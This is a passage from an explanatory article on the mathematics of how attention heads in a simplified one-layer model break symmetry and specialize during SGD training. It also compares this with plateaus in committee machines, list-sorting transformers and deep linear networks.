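The number m_hf is the alignment of head h with feature f. The score of a token x becomes

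w_h · x = m_h1 (k\*₁ · x) + … + m_hF (k\*_F · x) + u_h · x

Each dot product with a feature is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is θ_f for the relevant token and 0 for the others. The last term has mean 0 and variance equal to the squared length of u_h for every token, so it adds noise to the scores without helping to identify the relevant token.

The noise in the tokens is equally strong in all directions, so with one head, the direction of the remainder doesn't affect the loss. With several heads, the dot products between their remainders also affect it, because they determine how strongly the noise in different heads' scores is correlated. The alignments and these dot products, including each remainder's dot product with itself, determine the joint distribution of the scores and therefore the loss.

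Sagitova and colleagues call such quantities order parameters, a physics term for the few numbers that describe the overall state of a very large system. They collect the alignments in a matrix m and represent the remainders with a second matrix, r, the square root of the matrix of their dot products. Two heads and two features require four alignments and three numbers for the remainders, so seven numbers replace 20,000. Eight heads and three features require 60 numbers.

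The following example uses a three-token sequence in which the flipping feature is negative. Head 1 has alignments (1, 1), head 2 has alignments (1, −1), and neither has a remainder. The second and third columns give each token's dot products with the two features.

| Token | Constant feature | Flipping feature | Weight, head 1 | Weight, head 2 | Average weight | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
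| Relevant | 1.6 | −1.1 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Irrelevant A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Irrelevant B | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0 |

Head 2 finds the relevant token. For head 1, the two features nearly cancel, so the relevant token scores only 0.5, while irrelevant token A scores 1.4 by chance. The loss for this sequence is 0.40² + 0.34² + 0.07² = 0.28. In a sequence with a positive flipping feature, head 1 would usually do better than head 2.

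### From SGD to equations for the alignments

The same split simplifies training. Moving a head's vector a short distance along feature f changes the alignment m_hf by that distance and leaves the other alignments and the remainder as they were, apart from tiny effects that vanish for large D. A gradient step therefore changes each alignment in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that alignment. A similar argument applies to the remainders. In the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow, training follows the equations

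dm/dτ = −∂loss/∂m

dr/dτ = −∂loss/∂r

Here τ is the effective time, the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate γ. The right-hand sides contain only m and r, so we can calculate what happens next without knowing the thousands of individual weights.

These equations use the loss averaged over all possible sequences, whereas SGD uses batches of N_b sequences. Sagitova and colleagues prove that SGD follows the equations as D grows if γ/N_b becomes much smaller than 1/D and the numbers of tokens, heads and features stay fixed. The condition on γ/N_b holds if the batch size grows in proportion to D while the learning rate γ shrinks, or if the batch size stays constant and γ is far below 1/D. Every batch must also consist of new sequences. The equations do not cover training that reuses a fixed set of sequences, because heads can then fit accidental patterns in the set's noise.

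The equations have no simple general solution, so Sagitova and colleagues estimated the average loss from 100,000 random draws and advanced the order parameters in steps of 0.02. Each run took between a few minutes and half an hour on a GPU. But the loss has a simple approximate form close to a saddle, which let them derive by hand how heads begin to separate.

### Comparison with full simulations

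To test the reduction, Sagitova and colleagues trained all 20,000 weights of a two-head layer by SGD at D = 10,000, with ten tokens per sequence and a flipping signal with both strengths equal to 2. Each step used 10,000 new sequences and a learning rate of 0.02, so one unit of effective time took 50 steps and half a million sequences. The loss, the alignments with both features and the size of the remainders closely followed the predicted curves, both while the heads jointly aligned with the constant feature and when they later split along the flipping one. Sagitova and colleagues describe the agreement as very good, but they show it in plots and report no numerical error.

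Agreement was similar with five tokens per sequence, with a Gaussian signal and four heads, and with two alternatives to softmax. The simulated data came from the same model as the equations, so these tests confirm the mathematics at a finite dimension but do not measure how well the model describes real transformers.

The match between theory and simulation also depends on the starting point. For infinite D, a randomly initialized head has exactly zero alignment with every feature. At D = 10,000, the typical alignment is about 0.01, positive or negative. Heads with equal alignments never separate under the equations, so Sagitova and colleagues supplied the initial values of m and r measured in each simulation. From those values, the theory predicts the path of training, including the time of the split, which varies between runs because the initial values differ.

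### What the model leaves out

The model has one attention layer. Sagitova and colleagues left out feed-forward layers and the residual path, which adds a layer's output to its input, so that only attention could produce the answer. They wanted to compare several solvable models and find out which aspects of specialization the models share, and a more general model would not have served that purpose as well.

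The paper omits full value matrices because the noise fills all D dimensions evenly in both relevant and irrelevant tokens, so a value matrix could not filter out the irrelevant tokens while letting the relevant one through. It could usefully do little more than scale a head's output, an effect the paper examines separately. In a real transformer, relevant and irrelevant tokens may lie in different parts of the space, and value matrices, output matrices or feed-forward layers could then remove some of the irrelevant content. Misplaced attention may therefore harm performance more in this model than in practice.

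Catteau and colleagues think one vector per head suits a signal with only a few directions. They say it is technically possible to analyze heads with larger matrices, and that the theory could also accommodate a value matrix with a fixed number of trainable parameters.

The fixed query is a more serious restriction for comparisons with language models, because a head matches tokens against the same query in every sequence. Induction heads need a query that changes with the current token, so the retrieval model offers only an analogy for how they form. Duranthon and colleagues list the lack of a learned query as a limitation of their version, although the task does not require one.

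Sagitova and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the signal consists of a few random directions by using handwritten digits from the MNIST collection instead. Each sequence had five noisy patches of 784 pixels each, one of which also contained a faint digit. The features were no longer known exactly, so the researchers substituted the average image of each digit from 0 to 9. The heads specialized along these average images too.

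## How the symmetry between heads breaks

In the retrieval task, no head starts with an advantage over the others. The heads first learn together what the relevant tokens have in common on average, then stall at a saddle point. There, differences between the heads that are too small to affect the loss grow exponentially until the heads separate. Sagitova and colleagues prove parts of this account under simplifying assumptions, support another part with a heuristic argument, and test all of it in simulations.

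### The symmetric state

Two exact copies of a head receive equal gradients and stay equal. Randomly initialized heads are never exact copies, so analyzing the retrieval model requires a broader version of this argument. A set of heads is unspecialized if all of them have the same alignments with the features, all their remainders have the same length, and every pair of remainders has the same dot product. The vectors of such heads can still point in very different directions. The loss depends only on the alignments and on the dot products between remainders, and swapping heads doesn't change it, so the alignments of unspecialized heads all change in the same way. Under gradient flow, these heads therefore stay unspecialized.

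Random initialization comes close to this state. The initialization scale η sets the typical length of a head's starting vector, and its starting alignments are typically about η/√D. With η = 1 and D = 10,000, this is the 0.01 mentioned earlier, and the dot products between different heads are about as small. Two heads are then nearly perpendicular, but they are almost the same by the three criteria above, increasingly so as D grows.

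Other architectures also have states that training cannot leave. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) derives them from symmetries, such as reordering hidden units, and notes that these symmetries extend to transformers. For generic two-layer networks, it proves that all such states caused by the architecture come from symmetries.

### Moving together toward the mean signal

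At the start of training, each token receives a weight of about 1/L. If a feature has a nonzero mean across sequences, the relevant token has, on average, a higher dot product with it than the other tokens do. Any head can then reduce the loss by aligning with that feature. Sagitova and colleagues prove that the initial gradient pushes every head equally toward the mean signal. This push does not weaken as D grows, so the effective time the heads take to reach a given alignment does not depend on D. During this time, their alignments differ only by amounts of order 1/√D.

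In the flipping signal, only the constant feature has a nonzero mean, √ν₁. A small increase s in the relevant token's score raises its weight by about s(L − 1)/L². For heads with small starting weights, it follows from the loss formula that

initial speed of each head's alignment = 2(L − 1)√ν₁ / (HL²)

With L = 10, H = 2 and ν₁ = 2, the speed is 0.13 per unit of effective time. After one unit, the heads' alignment with the constant feature would be more than ten times its typical random starting value at D = 10,000. In the simulation with these settings, which used ν₂ = 2 and η = 1, an effective time of about 1 was indeed enough for the heads to begin learning the constant feature. (The formula ignores the heads' remainders, which are not small when η = 1, so it gives only the rough size of the effect.)

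Reaching effective time τ takes τ/γ steps of N_b sequences each, or τN_b/γ sequences in total. The equations for the alignments require γ/N_b to be much smaller than 1/D, so reaching even a fixed effective time takes somewhat more than order D sequences. In the simulation, one unit of effective time took 50 sequences for each of the 10,000 dimensions.

If every feature has mean zero, as in the Gaussian signal, there is no mean to learn, so this phase does not occur. The alignments stay near zero, and the heads start at the saddle.

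### Why moving apart lowers the loss

Once the heads have learned the mean, the weights of the remaining features average to zero. If a head aligns slightly with one of these features, it raises the relevant token's score in some sequences and lowers it in others. To first order these effects cancel, so the gradient along the feature is zero. Whether the heads leave this point depends on the curvature of the loss.

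A sequence of four tokens shows where the curvature comes from. The three irrelevant tokens score 0, and if the relevant token also scores 0, its weight is 0.25. If instead one head scores it +1 and another scores it −1, the weights are 0.475 and 0.109. Their average is 0.292, which is better than 0.25, and if the feature changes sign, the two heads exchange roles. The average improves because a softmax weight below one half rises more when the score increases than it falls when the score decreases by the same amount. In a sequence of only two tokens, the same scores give weights of 0.731 and 0.269, which average exactly 0.5, so splitting brings no benefit.

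The full calculation has to include the noise in all the tokens. Take one feature with mean zero and signal strength ν, and suppose the heads have small alignments m₁ to m_H with it and no remainders. Let z_j be the dot product of token j with the feature, and let d_j be z_j minus its average over the sequence. The average of d_j² over the sequence is v. For small alignments, the softmax weight of token j in head h is approximately

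a_hj ≈ (1/L) × [1 + m_h d_j + m_h²(d_j² − v)/2]

Averaging over the heads replaces m_h by its mean, P, and m_h² by the mean of the squares, Q. If Δ_j is the resulting change in the averaged weight of token j, the changes add up to zero, and the loss for one sequence becomes

loss = 1 − 1/L − 2Δ_relevant + (Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δ_L²)

The third term is the benefit of giving the relevant token more weight. Its first-order part vanishes on average because the feature has mean zero. In the second-order part, the noise cancels because it is equally strong in every token, and the average of d² − v for the relevant token is ν(L − 1)(L − 2)/L². The last term is the cost of spreading the weights unevenly. To second order it depends only on P, since P multiplies the first-order changes. Averaged over all sequences, the result is

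loss ≈ 1 − 1/L − Qν(L − 1)(L − 2)/L³ + P²(L − 1)(L + ν)/L³

When the heads move apart so that their alignments sum to zero, P is zero and the penalty disappears. Their first-order responses to noise cancel in the average, while their second-order benefits add up. If all the heads move by the same amount m, then Q = P² = m², so they get the same benefit but also incur the penalty.

### The two growth rates

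Close to the saddle, the slope of this loss is proportional to the alignments themselves, so gradient flow makes them grow or decay exponentially at the following rates:

heads splitting apart: 2(L − 1)ν(1 − 2/L) / (HL²)

heads moving together: 2(L − 1)[ν(1 − 3/L) − 1] / (HL²)

Sagitova and colleagues give the expansion of the loss in a more general form that covers several features at once. The explicit rates here are calculated from the coefficients of that expansion.

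With L = 4 and H = 4, the factor 2(L − 1)/(HL²) is 6/64 = 0.09375. A feature of strength 8 then gives 0.09375 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.375 for splitting and 0.09375 × (8 × 0.25 − 1) = 0.094 for moving together. Both movements lower the loss, but splitting is four times as fast. A feature of strength 2 gives 0.094 for splitting and −0.047 for moving together. Because the second rate is negative, a shared alignment shrinks back toward zero, and the heads can start to learn this feature only by separating. In general, moving together lowers the loss only if the feature's strength ν is greater than L/(L − 3), so with three tokens it never does at any strength.

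Any set of starting alignments can be split into their average and each head's deviation from it. The average changes at the rate for moving together, and the deviations change at the rate for splitting. The table tracks four heads whose alignments initially average 0.005.

| Head | Start | Strength 8, after time 5 | Strength 2, after time 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.106 | 0.100 |
| 2 | −0.010 | −0.090 | −0.096 |
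| 3 | 0.000 | −0.025 | −0.031 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

The deviations grow 6.5-fold for both features, but take four times as long to do so for the weaker one. The common part grows 1.6-fold for the stronger feature and shrinks to 39 per cent of its starting value for the weaker one. Each feature in a signal has its own rate, and these rates are the starting point for explaining the order in which heads learn the features.

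The rates are the same for every pattern of alignments that adds up to zero. With four heads, for example, two can move one way and two the other, or one can move far while the other three move a little in the opposite direction. Near the saddle, the random starting values therefore decide which head goes where. The rates are inversely proportional to the number of heads, H, because each head supplies 1/H of the output, so with the same learning rate, eight heads would separate half as fast as four.

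This early growth barely lowers the loss. For L = 4 and a strength of 8, alignments of +0.1 and −0.1 lower the loss from 0.75 by only 0.0075, and alignments of +0.01 and −0.01 lower it by less than 0.0001. As in the two-weight example at the beginning, the loss stays nearly flat and then appears to drop suddenly, even though the growth is steady.

### How long the heads wait

The specialization time, τˢ, is the first time at which the alignments of some pair of heads differ by more than a fixed amount δ. If a difference starts at the size η/√D and grows at rate c, the time it needs is approximately

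τˢ ≈ [log(√D/η) + log δ] / c

Here log is the natural logarithm. With c = 0.375, η = 1 and δ = 1, the formula gives 12.3 for D = 10,000 and 18.4 for D = 1,000,000, so a hundredfold increase in dimension lengthens the wait by only half. Sagitova and colleagues prove that, for a small mean signal and a small η, the heads begin to specialize after an effective time of order log D. The features must also vary in some direction other than that of the mean, because otherwise splitting would not lower the loss.

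Each unit of effective time uses somewhat more than order D sequences, so specialization needs somewhat more than order D log D sequences. In the simulation at D = 10,000, the heads' alignments with the flipping feature stayed close to zero until a time of about 10. Reaching that time took 500 steps and 5 million sequences, ten times as many as the first phase.

In the limit of infinite D, the starting alignments are exactly zero and gradient flow would leave the heads at the saddle forever. To cover this case, the proof takes into account the noise from SGD batches. It sets the learning rate per sequence slightly lower than before:

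γ/N_b = constant / D^(1 + 2ζ)

The curvature multiplies whatever alignment already exists, while the noise adds small random steps of constant typical size to the alignments. Early steps matter most because they have the longest time to grow. This gives a sample count of order D^(1 + 2ζ) log D, where ζ is positive but can be arbitrarily small, so D log D is a convenient shorthand.

The proof covers only signals with zero mean, so the saddle lies at zero alignment. The paper suggests that similar reasoning should work for heads that have first learned a nonzero mean, but does not carry it out. The lemma also states that escape happens with high probability, but the last step of its proof shows only that the probability stays above some fixed positive value.

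Noise can also push a network back toward symmetry. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) studied sets of weights that SGD never leaves once it enters them, including sets in which some units are redundant or have vanished. They found that strong gradient noise can attract a network to these sets, even where they contain saddles or local maxima of the training loss, and they observed this attraction in trained deep networks. The retrieval analysis uses a learning rate low enough to keep the noise weak, so it does not rule out that larger learning rates push real heads back toward redundancy.

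### The conjecture of a sharp transition

Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that, as D grows, the specialization time divided by log(√D/η) approaches a fixed number that is the same for every run and does not depend on η or on the threshold δ. The conjecture is unproven. If it holds, the separation of the heads would be a phase transition in time.

The argument for it starts from the exponential growth just described. Near the saddle, it replaces the loss by its quadratic approximation and keeps only the direction in which the heads separate fastest. Let the initial difference in this direction be g × η/√D, where g is a random number whose typical size does not depend on D or η. The heads reach the saddle at a time τᵘ, which does not depend on D either. The difference reaches δ when

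τˢ = τᵘ + [log(√D/η) + log δ − log g] / c

Dividing by log(√D/η) leaves 1/c plus terms that shrink toward zero. Only those terms depend on the starting weights and on δ. The rate c varies a little with the features drawn, but this variation disappears as D grows.

For example, suppose c = 0.375 and one run starts with a difference three times as large as another's. The first run specializes earlier by log 3 / 0.375 = 2.9 units of time, whatever the dimension. With η = 1, the main part of the wait is 12.3 units at D = 10,000 and 24.6 at D = 100,000,000, so the same gap falls from 24 per cent of the wait to 12 per cent. As D grows, the gap between the runs and the duration of the split stay the same in absolute time but the wait gets longer, so the split looks more and more like a step on the rescaled time axis. It approaches a step slowly, because halving the relative gap requires squaring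 D.

The argument is heuristic because it assumes that the quadratic approximation holds until the difference reaches δ, neglects slower directions, and treats the escape as free of noise. To test its conclusion, Sagitova and colleagues trained two heads by SGD on the flipping signal, with five tokens per sequence, strengths of 2 and δ = 0.2. They varied D and η and repeated each setting 100 times. The mean rescaled times for different dimensions approached the same value as √D/η increased. The variance between runs also fell, but reducing η at a fixed D did not bring it to zero. This agrees with the argument, because at finite D the rate c still varies between draws of the features.

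They ran a similar test on the handwritten digits, where D is fixed at 784 and only η can shrink. Ten heads learned to detect the digits, again in 100 runs per setting. The rescaled time at which the heads separated along each average digit converged to a value that was the same across runs but differed between digits. The transition can therefore be sharp without the random features of the original task, although it still requires very small starting weights. This transition occurs during training, whereas Catteau and colleagues use the same model to study separate transitions that occur as the dataset grows.

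### Stronger signals and larger starting weights

The theorem on the specialization phase assumes a small mean signal and a small η, both independent of D. A small mean ensures that the heads' joint movement leaves their alignments close to zero, where the expansion of the loss is accurate, and a small η limits the noise that the remainders add to the scores. The simulations violated both assumptions. In the run with ten tokens, the mean signal had a length of 1.41 and η was 1, yet the heads went through the same phases. In the flipping task with two, four, five and eight heads, Sagitova and colleagues also saw all the heads first align with the constant feature and then diverge along the flipping one. With more heads, some diverged further from the average. The remainders shrank toward zero even when they started with lengths of order one.

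The growth rates do not carry over in the same way. For L = 10, H = 2 and ν = 2, the small-mean formula gives a splitting rate of 0.144. At that rate, growth from 0.01 to 1 would take an effective time of about 32, but the heads in the simulation began to separate at about 10. The formula describes a saddle near zero alignment, whereas these heads plateaued when they were already strongly aligned with the constant feature, and their remainders were large at the start. The simple rates explain why splitting is faster than moving together, but when the mean signal is strong, correctly predicting the time of the split requires the full equations.

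A strong constant feature also limits how different the heads become. After training, the cosine similarity between two heads' vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) increases with ν₁ and decreases with ν₂. Both heads keep the component along the constant feature, and only the flipping feature makes them differ.

### The same plateau in hidden units

Ordinary hidden units go through a very similar process. Saad and Solla's 1995 paper *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* analyzes a network called a soft committee machine, which has N inputs and K hidden units. Each unit applies an S-shaped function to the dot product of the input with its own weight vector. The output is the unweighted sum of the units, just as a layer's output in the retrieval task is the unweighted average of its heads. The network learns to imitate a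 teacher network whose M hidden units have fixed weight vectors, and every training example is new. For large N, the overlaps between the weight vectors follow a closed set of equations, with time measured as the number of examples divided by N.

With three units in each network and a learning rate of 0.1, the student's units quickly became equally aligned with all three of the teacher's. Theory for small learning rates gives an overlap of 1/√15, or 0.26, for every pair of student and teacher units. The error plateaus at about 0.02 in this state because no student unit represents any particular teacher unit. The state is unstable, so the tiny differences from the random start eventually grow. Each student unit then moves toward a different teacher unit and away from the others, in an arbitrary pairing, and the error falls to zero.

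Saad and Solla also analyzed the beginning of the escape by treating the deviations from the symmetric state as small. If a unit's overlap with its future partner grows by r, its overlap with each of the other teacher units changes by −r/(K − 1). To first order this leaves the error unchanged, so here too the loss gives no early sign of the separation. The deviation grows exponentially with a time constant of

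(π/2K) × (2K − 1)^(1/2) × (2K + 1)^(3/2)

once one measures time in units scaled by the learning rate. For K = 3 the constant is 21.7, and for large K it approaches 2πK. A larger number of interchangeable units therefore slows the escape, as a larger number of heads does in the retrieval model. The plateau is also longer when the initial differences are smaller or the learning rate is lower. The calculation used initial overlaps of at most 10⁻¹². Random vectors would typically have overlaps that small only with about 10²⁴ inputs, so the plateau in this example is much longer than one would expect in a network of realistic size.

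Even on the plateau, the student units differed from one another, although they were not specialized. Their weight vectors had different components perpendicular to all the teacher's vectors. These components, which correspond to the remainders of attention heads, raised the error slightly and tended to disappear at very low learning rates.

The teacher's vectors all had the same length and were perpendicular to one another, and the student units specialized at the same time. Heads in the retrieval task also learn two features together when the features are equally strong, but they learn features of unequal strength over several stages.

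Later work on committee machines showed that the length of the plateau depends on the training method as well as the symmetry. Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's weight vectors are more strongly correlated. With natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the network's output, the plateau vanished in the limit of a low learning rate. In *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Vicente and Caticha derived learning rules optimized for rapid progress and obtained much shorter plateaus. They attribute the faster escape to a mechanism that amplifies fluctuations, which helps the units become different.

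## How signal structure sets the order of learning

In the retrieval task, the order in which heads learn features of unequal strength depends mainly on the signal structure, which is the mean and covariance of the feature weights θ across sequences.

### Mean and covariance

The mean drives the heads' joint movement at the start of training. Once the heads have learned the mean, the remaining structure is the covariance, which describes how much each weight varies around its mean and whether the weights vary together. For two features, the covariance is a 2×2 matrix with the variances on the diagonal and the average product of the two weights' deviations from their means off the diagonal. In the flipping signal, the first weight never varies and the second has variance ν₂, so the heads can split along only the second feature. In the Gaussian signal, the mean is zero and the weights vary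 independently, so the signal structure reduces to a list of variances.

If the weights are correlated, the heads learn combinations of the original features rather than the features one by one. Suppose two weights with mean zero each have variance 5, and their average product is 3. Then (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 has variance (5 + 5 + 6)/2 = 8, and (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2 has variance (5 + 5 − 6)/2 = 2. These two combinations are uncorrelated, so the signal has one direction of strength 8 and another of strength 2. Such directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues.

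Some signals do not set an order in which heads learn individual features. Sagitova and colleagues also extend the flipping signal to more than two features. Each sequence contains exactly one feature, always with weight √ν. The mean is the same for all F features, so the heads first align with their sum. Every direction perpendicular to that sum then has the same variance, ν/F, so the theory predicts no order among them.

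### From the largest variance to the smallest

Near the saddle, the rate at which heads split along a feature is proportional to the feature's variance. With four tokens and four heads, the rates calculated earlier were 0.375 for a feature of strength 8 and 0.094 for one of strength 2. With D = 10,000 and an initialization scale of η = 0.1, the alignments start at about 0.001 and have to grow roughly a thousandfold. Dividing log(√D/η) = log 1000 = 6.9 by each rate gives a first estimate of the two waiting times:

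strength 8: 6.9 / 0.375 ≈ 18

strength 2: 6.9 / 0.094 ≈ 74

The heads' alignments with both features grow from the beginning, but by time 18 alignment with the weaker feature has reached only about 0.006. By then the heads have split along the stronger feature and are approaching a second saddle. At that saddle, changing their alignments with the stronger feature no longer lowers the loss, and the loss stalls until the split along the weaker feature is large enough to reduce it. Sagitova and colleagues call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, with one departure from a saddle for each distinct variance.

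The proof covers only the beginning of this sequence. A lemma gives the curvature of the loss at the first saddle, assuming a small mean signal and heads without remainders. Under these assumptions, the loss falls fastest along the directions of largest variance. The later steps rest on heuristic arguments about the shape of the loss and on numerical integration of the equations for the alignments. In one such calculation, eight heads learned three Gaussian features of strengths 20, 10.5 and 1 from sequences of five tokens. The early growth rates were 0.48, 0.25 and 0.024, so the weakest feature should take about twenty times as long to learn as the strongest. The heads learned the features in order of strength, and runs from other starting values behaved similarly.

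When two features have similar strengths, chance can affect the order of learning more than variance does. In the four-head example, a feature of strength 7 has an estimated waiting time of 21, less than three units longer than that of the feature of strength 8. A threefold difference in the starting alignments shifts the time of a split by about as much, so at D = 10,000 the weaker feature could be learned first in some runs. The gap between the two estimates grows with the logarithm of D, but the effect of the starting values does not, so the order becomes more reliable in larger models.

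Sagitova and colleagues compare the sequence with the order in which language models learn common word pairs, then longer phrases and induction. The resemblance is suggestive, but it does not test the variance rule, because the language-model experiments did not measure a variance for any of these skills.

### How learned features slow later ones

The estimate of 74 assumes that the weaker feature keeps its early growth rate. That rate came from the curvature at a point where every head gave every token the same weight, and the first split changes those weights.

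Before the split, as in the earlier four-token example, scores of +1 and −1 raise the relevant token's average weight from 0.25 to 0.292. After the split, in a sequence where the stronger feature is prominent, a head on the right side might give the relevant token a weight of 0.85 and a head on the wrong side 0.02. The same variation in score lowers the first head's average weight by 0.043 and raises the second's by only 0.010. Learning the weaker feature therefore does more harm than good in such sequences, and helps mainly in those where the stronger feature is faint.

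The loss formula shows how quickly the change sets in. Suppose two heads have a small alignment M with the feature of strength 8, the other two have −M, and none has a remainder. Expanding the loss to second order in M gives two growth rates for the feature of strength 2. The higher one applies if each pair of heads that moved together now separates, and the lower one if the heads repeat the first split:

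pairs separate: 0.094 − 0.867M²

first split repeated: 0.094 − 1.125M²

With M = 0.2, the rates fall to 0.059 and 0.049. The expansion fails for alignments of order one, so it cannot give the rate on the second plateau, but in this example the correction suggests a later split. The total time is sensitive to the rate. If the rate halved at time 18 and stayed at that value, the second split would come at about 129 instead of 74.

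A second lemma by Sagitova and colleagues covers the general case, for independent features with mean zero and small learned alignments. One term in it makes the curvature less favorable for all heads equally, and another penalizes repeating an earlier pattern. A third depends on how far each head has already moved. The lemma does not determine the sign of this third term, so it does not show that learned features always slow later ones.

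### Why softmax heads learn combinations

A feature's pattern is the list of the four heads' alignments with it. Two patterns are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. Because of the penalty on repeated patterns, each new feature tends to split the heads in a pattern orthogonal to all the earlier ones, as in this table.

| Head | Strength 8 | Strength 2 | Product |
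|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − |
| 4 | − | − | + |

Each head has learned a combination of both features, and every combination of signs has a matching head. If the second split had repeated the first, two heads would be plus-plus and two would be minus-minus, and no head would fit a sequence in which one feature is positive and the other negative.

In numerical calculations, Sagitova and colleagues found all four combinations with four heads and two features, and all eight with eight heads and three features. The number of combinations doubles with every feature, so a layer soon has too few heads to cover them. H heads also allow at most H − 1 patterns that each sum to zero and are orthogonal to one another. Four heads could fit a third feature with the pattern +, −, −, +, but a fourth feature would have to reuse part of an earlier split.

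Orthogonality alone does not explain why the heads combine features. Heads 1 and 2 could align with only the stronger feature, with opposite signs, and heads 3 and 4 could do the same with the weaker one. The resulting patterns, (+, −, 0, 0) and (0, 0, +, −), are also orthogonal. A likely reason the heads combine features instead is that zero alignment is unstable. Any head that starts with a small deviation from the average moves further from it, so the first split involves all the heads, and the second feature is added to alignments that already exist. The form of the softmax also matters. In the same calculations, heads tended to learn single features under an alternative that normalizes all heads jointly.

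### Excursions

The early growth does not guarantee that heads split evenly between the two sides of a feature. The random start may put five heads on one side and three on the other, with the three moving further. For a signal that is positive as often as negative, this split is worse than four against four. If heads on the correct side attend only to the relevant token and the others spread their attention evenly over three irrelevant tokens, the average loss is 0.354 for the five-to-three split and 0.333 for the even one.

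Sagitova and colleagues saw such misplaced heads move to the correct side in a run with eight heads. Too many heads were on one side of a feature at first, but some later crossed to the other, and the split was even by the end. They call this crossing an excursion. A head that changes sides has to pass through zero alignment, so its alignment in the middle of training may be a poor predictor of its final role.

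They conclude that having several softmax heads helps SGD avoid poor local minima. They base this on individual numerical runs and do not prove that training always corrects misplaced heads. The final arrangement of heads depends on the starting weights, which is one reason they do not try to describe late training completely.

### Equal strengths and handwritten digits

If differences in variance cause heads to learn features one after the other, heads should learn features of equal variance at the same time. Sagitova and colleagues compared two Gaussian signals with two features each and sequences of four tokens, using two, five and eight heads. The heads learned the features one after the other when the feature strengths were 8 and 2, and at the same time when both were 2. This is good evidence within the model, because the number of features, the architecture and the type of distribution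 stayed the same.

Handwritten digits are a harder test because the researchers did not choose their covariance. They took 10,000 MNIST images, scaled each pixel to between 0 and 1, and subtracted the average image. This makes the mean signal zero, so training starts at the saddle. For each sequence, they multiplied a randomly chosen image by 0.3 and added it to one of five noise patches, whose pixels had variance 1. At this noise level, no single pixel reveals the digit, so a head has to combine many of them.

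To time the stages, they measured how far the alignments of ten heads with each average digit deviated from the heads' mean. A digit's specialization time was the moment at which these deviations, taken together as the length of a vector, exceeded 1. These are the times that, for small starting weights, agreed across 100 runs but differed between digits. (The researchers plot the ten values without listing them.)

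The times were consistent between runs, which shows that the data determine the timing even when the features come from real images. The researchers did not compare the times with the variance in each direction, so this result does not confirm the variance rule. The theory also ranks the eigenvectors of the images' covariance, which are different from the average digits. The average digits overlap, and if the sample contains equal numbers of each digit, they add up to zero after the subtraction. A stricter test would rank the eigenvectors by variance and check whether the heads learn them in that order. The mixing of features did carry over to real images, as the trained heads' vectors each showed several digits blended together when displayed as images.

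### How spacing decides which components form

The statistics of the data can determine which specialized components exist at the end of training, as well as when they appear. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) shows this in one-layer transformers without feed-forward layers, trained to sort lists of numbers. The standard model has two heads. It receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50, followed by a separator, and has to output them in increasing order. A single head can sort perfectly by giving most weight to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one and copying it to the output.

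The two-head model could sort within about a hundred steps, with both heads copying overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the numbers into separate ranges, which Urdshals and Urdshals call vocabulary-splitting. The local learning coefficient fell as the ranges separated, so by this measure the specialized solution was simpler. The split still appeared without weight decay, though it was noisier. Weight decay pulls weights toward zero throughout training, and people often credit it with favoring simple solutions.

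Models trained on lists with smaller gaps between neighboring numbers went through the same stages, but then one head's ranges shrank until it switched to a different role, called copy-suppression. The other head now copied numbers from the whole range, while the first counteracted the copying. Removing the suppressing head left the accuracy unchanged but made the predictions slightly less confident.

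To find the cause, Urdshals and Urdshals built training sets with different gaps. The table covers two-head models trained on lists of ten numbers with an average gap of 5.0 to 5.2.

| Variance of the gaps | Components after training |
|---|---|
| 4.9 to 6.8 | One head sorts; the other has very small weights |
| 7.6 to 10.5 | Copying and copy-suppression |
| 10.8 to 11.0 | Vocabulary-splitting |

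Their explanation is that lists with regular gaps are easier to sort, so a second head helps too little to withstand weight decay. Greater variety in the gaps makes the second head useful enough to keep, first for making small corrections and then for handling a range of its own. They did not test how changing the strength of weight decay would move the boundaries in the table. They trained the standard model with only three random seeds, and for some training sets the outcome depended on the seed.

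The average gap also influenced the form of specialization. Among models that split the vocabulary into ranges, smaller gaps were associated with more ranges, each narrower. A head has to distinguish the next number from the one after it, so its attention must fall off more steeply when numbers are close together. A narrower range allows a steeper slope for weights of a given size. The average slope multiplied by the average gap stayed close to 0.5 while the gap varied about tenfold.

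The mean and variance of the gaps do not fully determine which behavior a model learns. Lists of 22 numbers with an average gap of 2.3 and a variance of 2.6 led to vocabulary-splitting, while lists of ten numbers with almost the same values, 2.4 and 2.7, led to copy-suppression. Training history also matters. When Urdshals and Urdshals moved a vocabulary-splitting model to lists with small gaps, it changed to copy-suppression, but a copy-suppressing model did not change to vocabulary-splitting when they trained it on the standard lists.

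In the sorting experiment, variance describes the spacing of the numbers to be sorted, whereas in the retrieval task the variance ν describes the strength of a hidden feature. The sorting results therefore do not test the rule that heads learn high-variance features first. They come from a model with learned queries, keys and values, and support the broader claim that the structure of the data shapes specialization.

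### Ordered learning in deep linear networks

Ordered learning does not require attention, or even specialized parts. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that multiplies its input by two weight matrices in a row, with no softmax or other nonlinear function. It learns which properties belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly and a rose has petals. They broke the correlations between items and properties into independent patterns, called modes. One mode separates animals from plants, and a weaker one separates birds from fish. Each mode has a strength s, and if its learned strength starts at a small value ε, the time the network needs to learn it is approximately

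time = (1/s) × log(s/ε)

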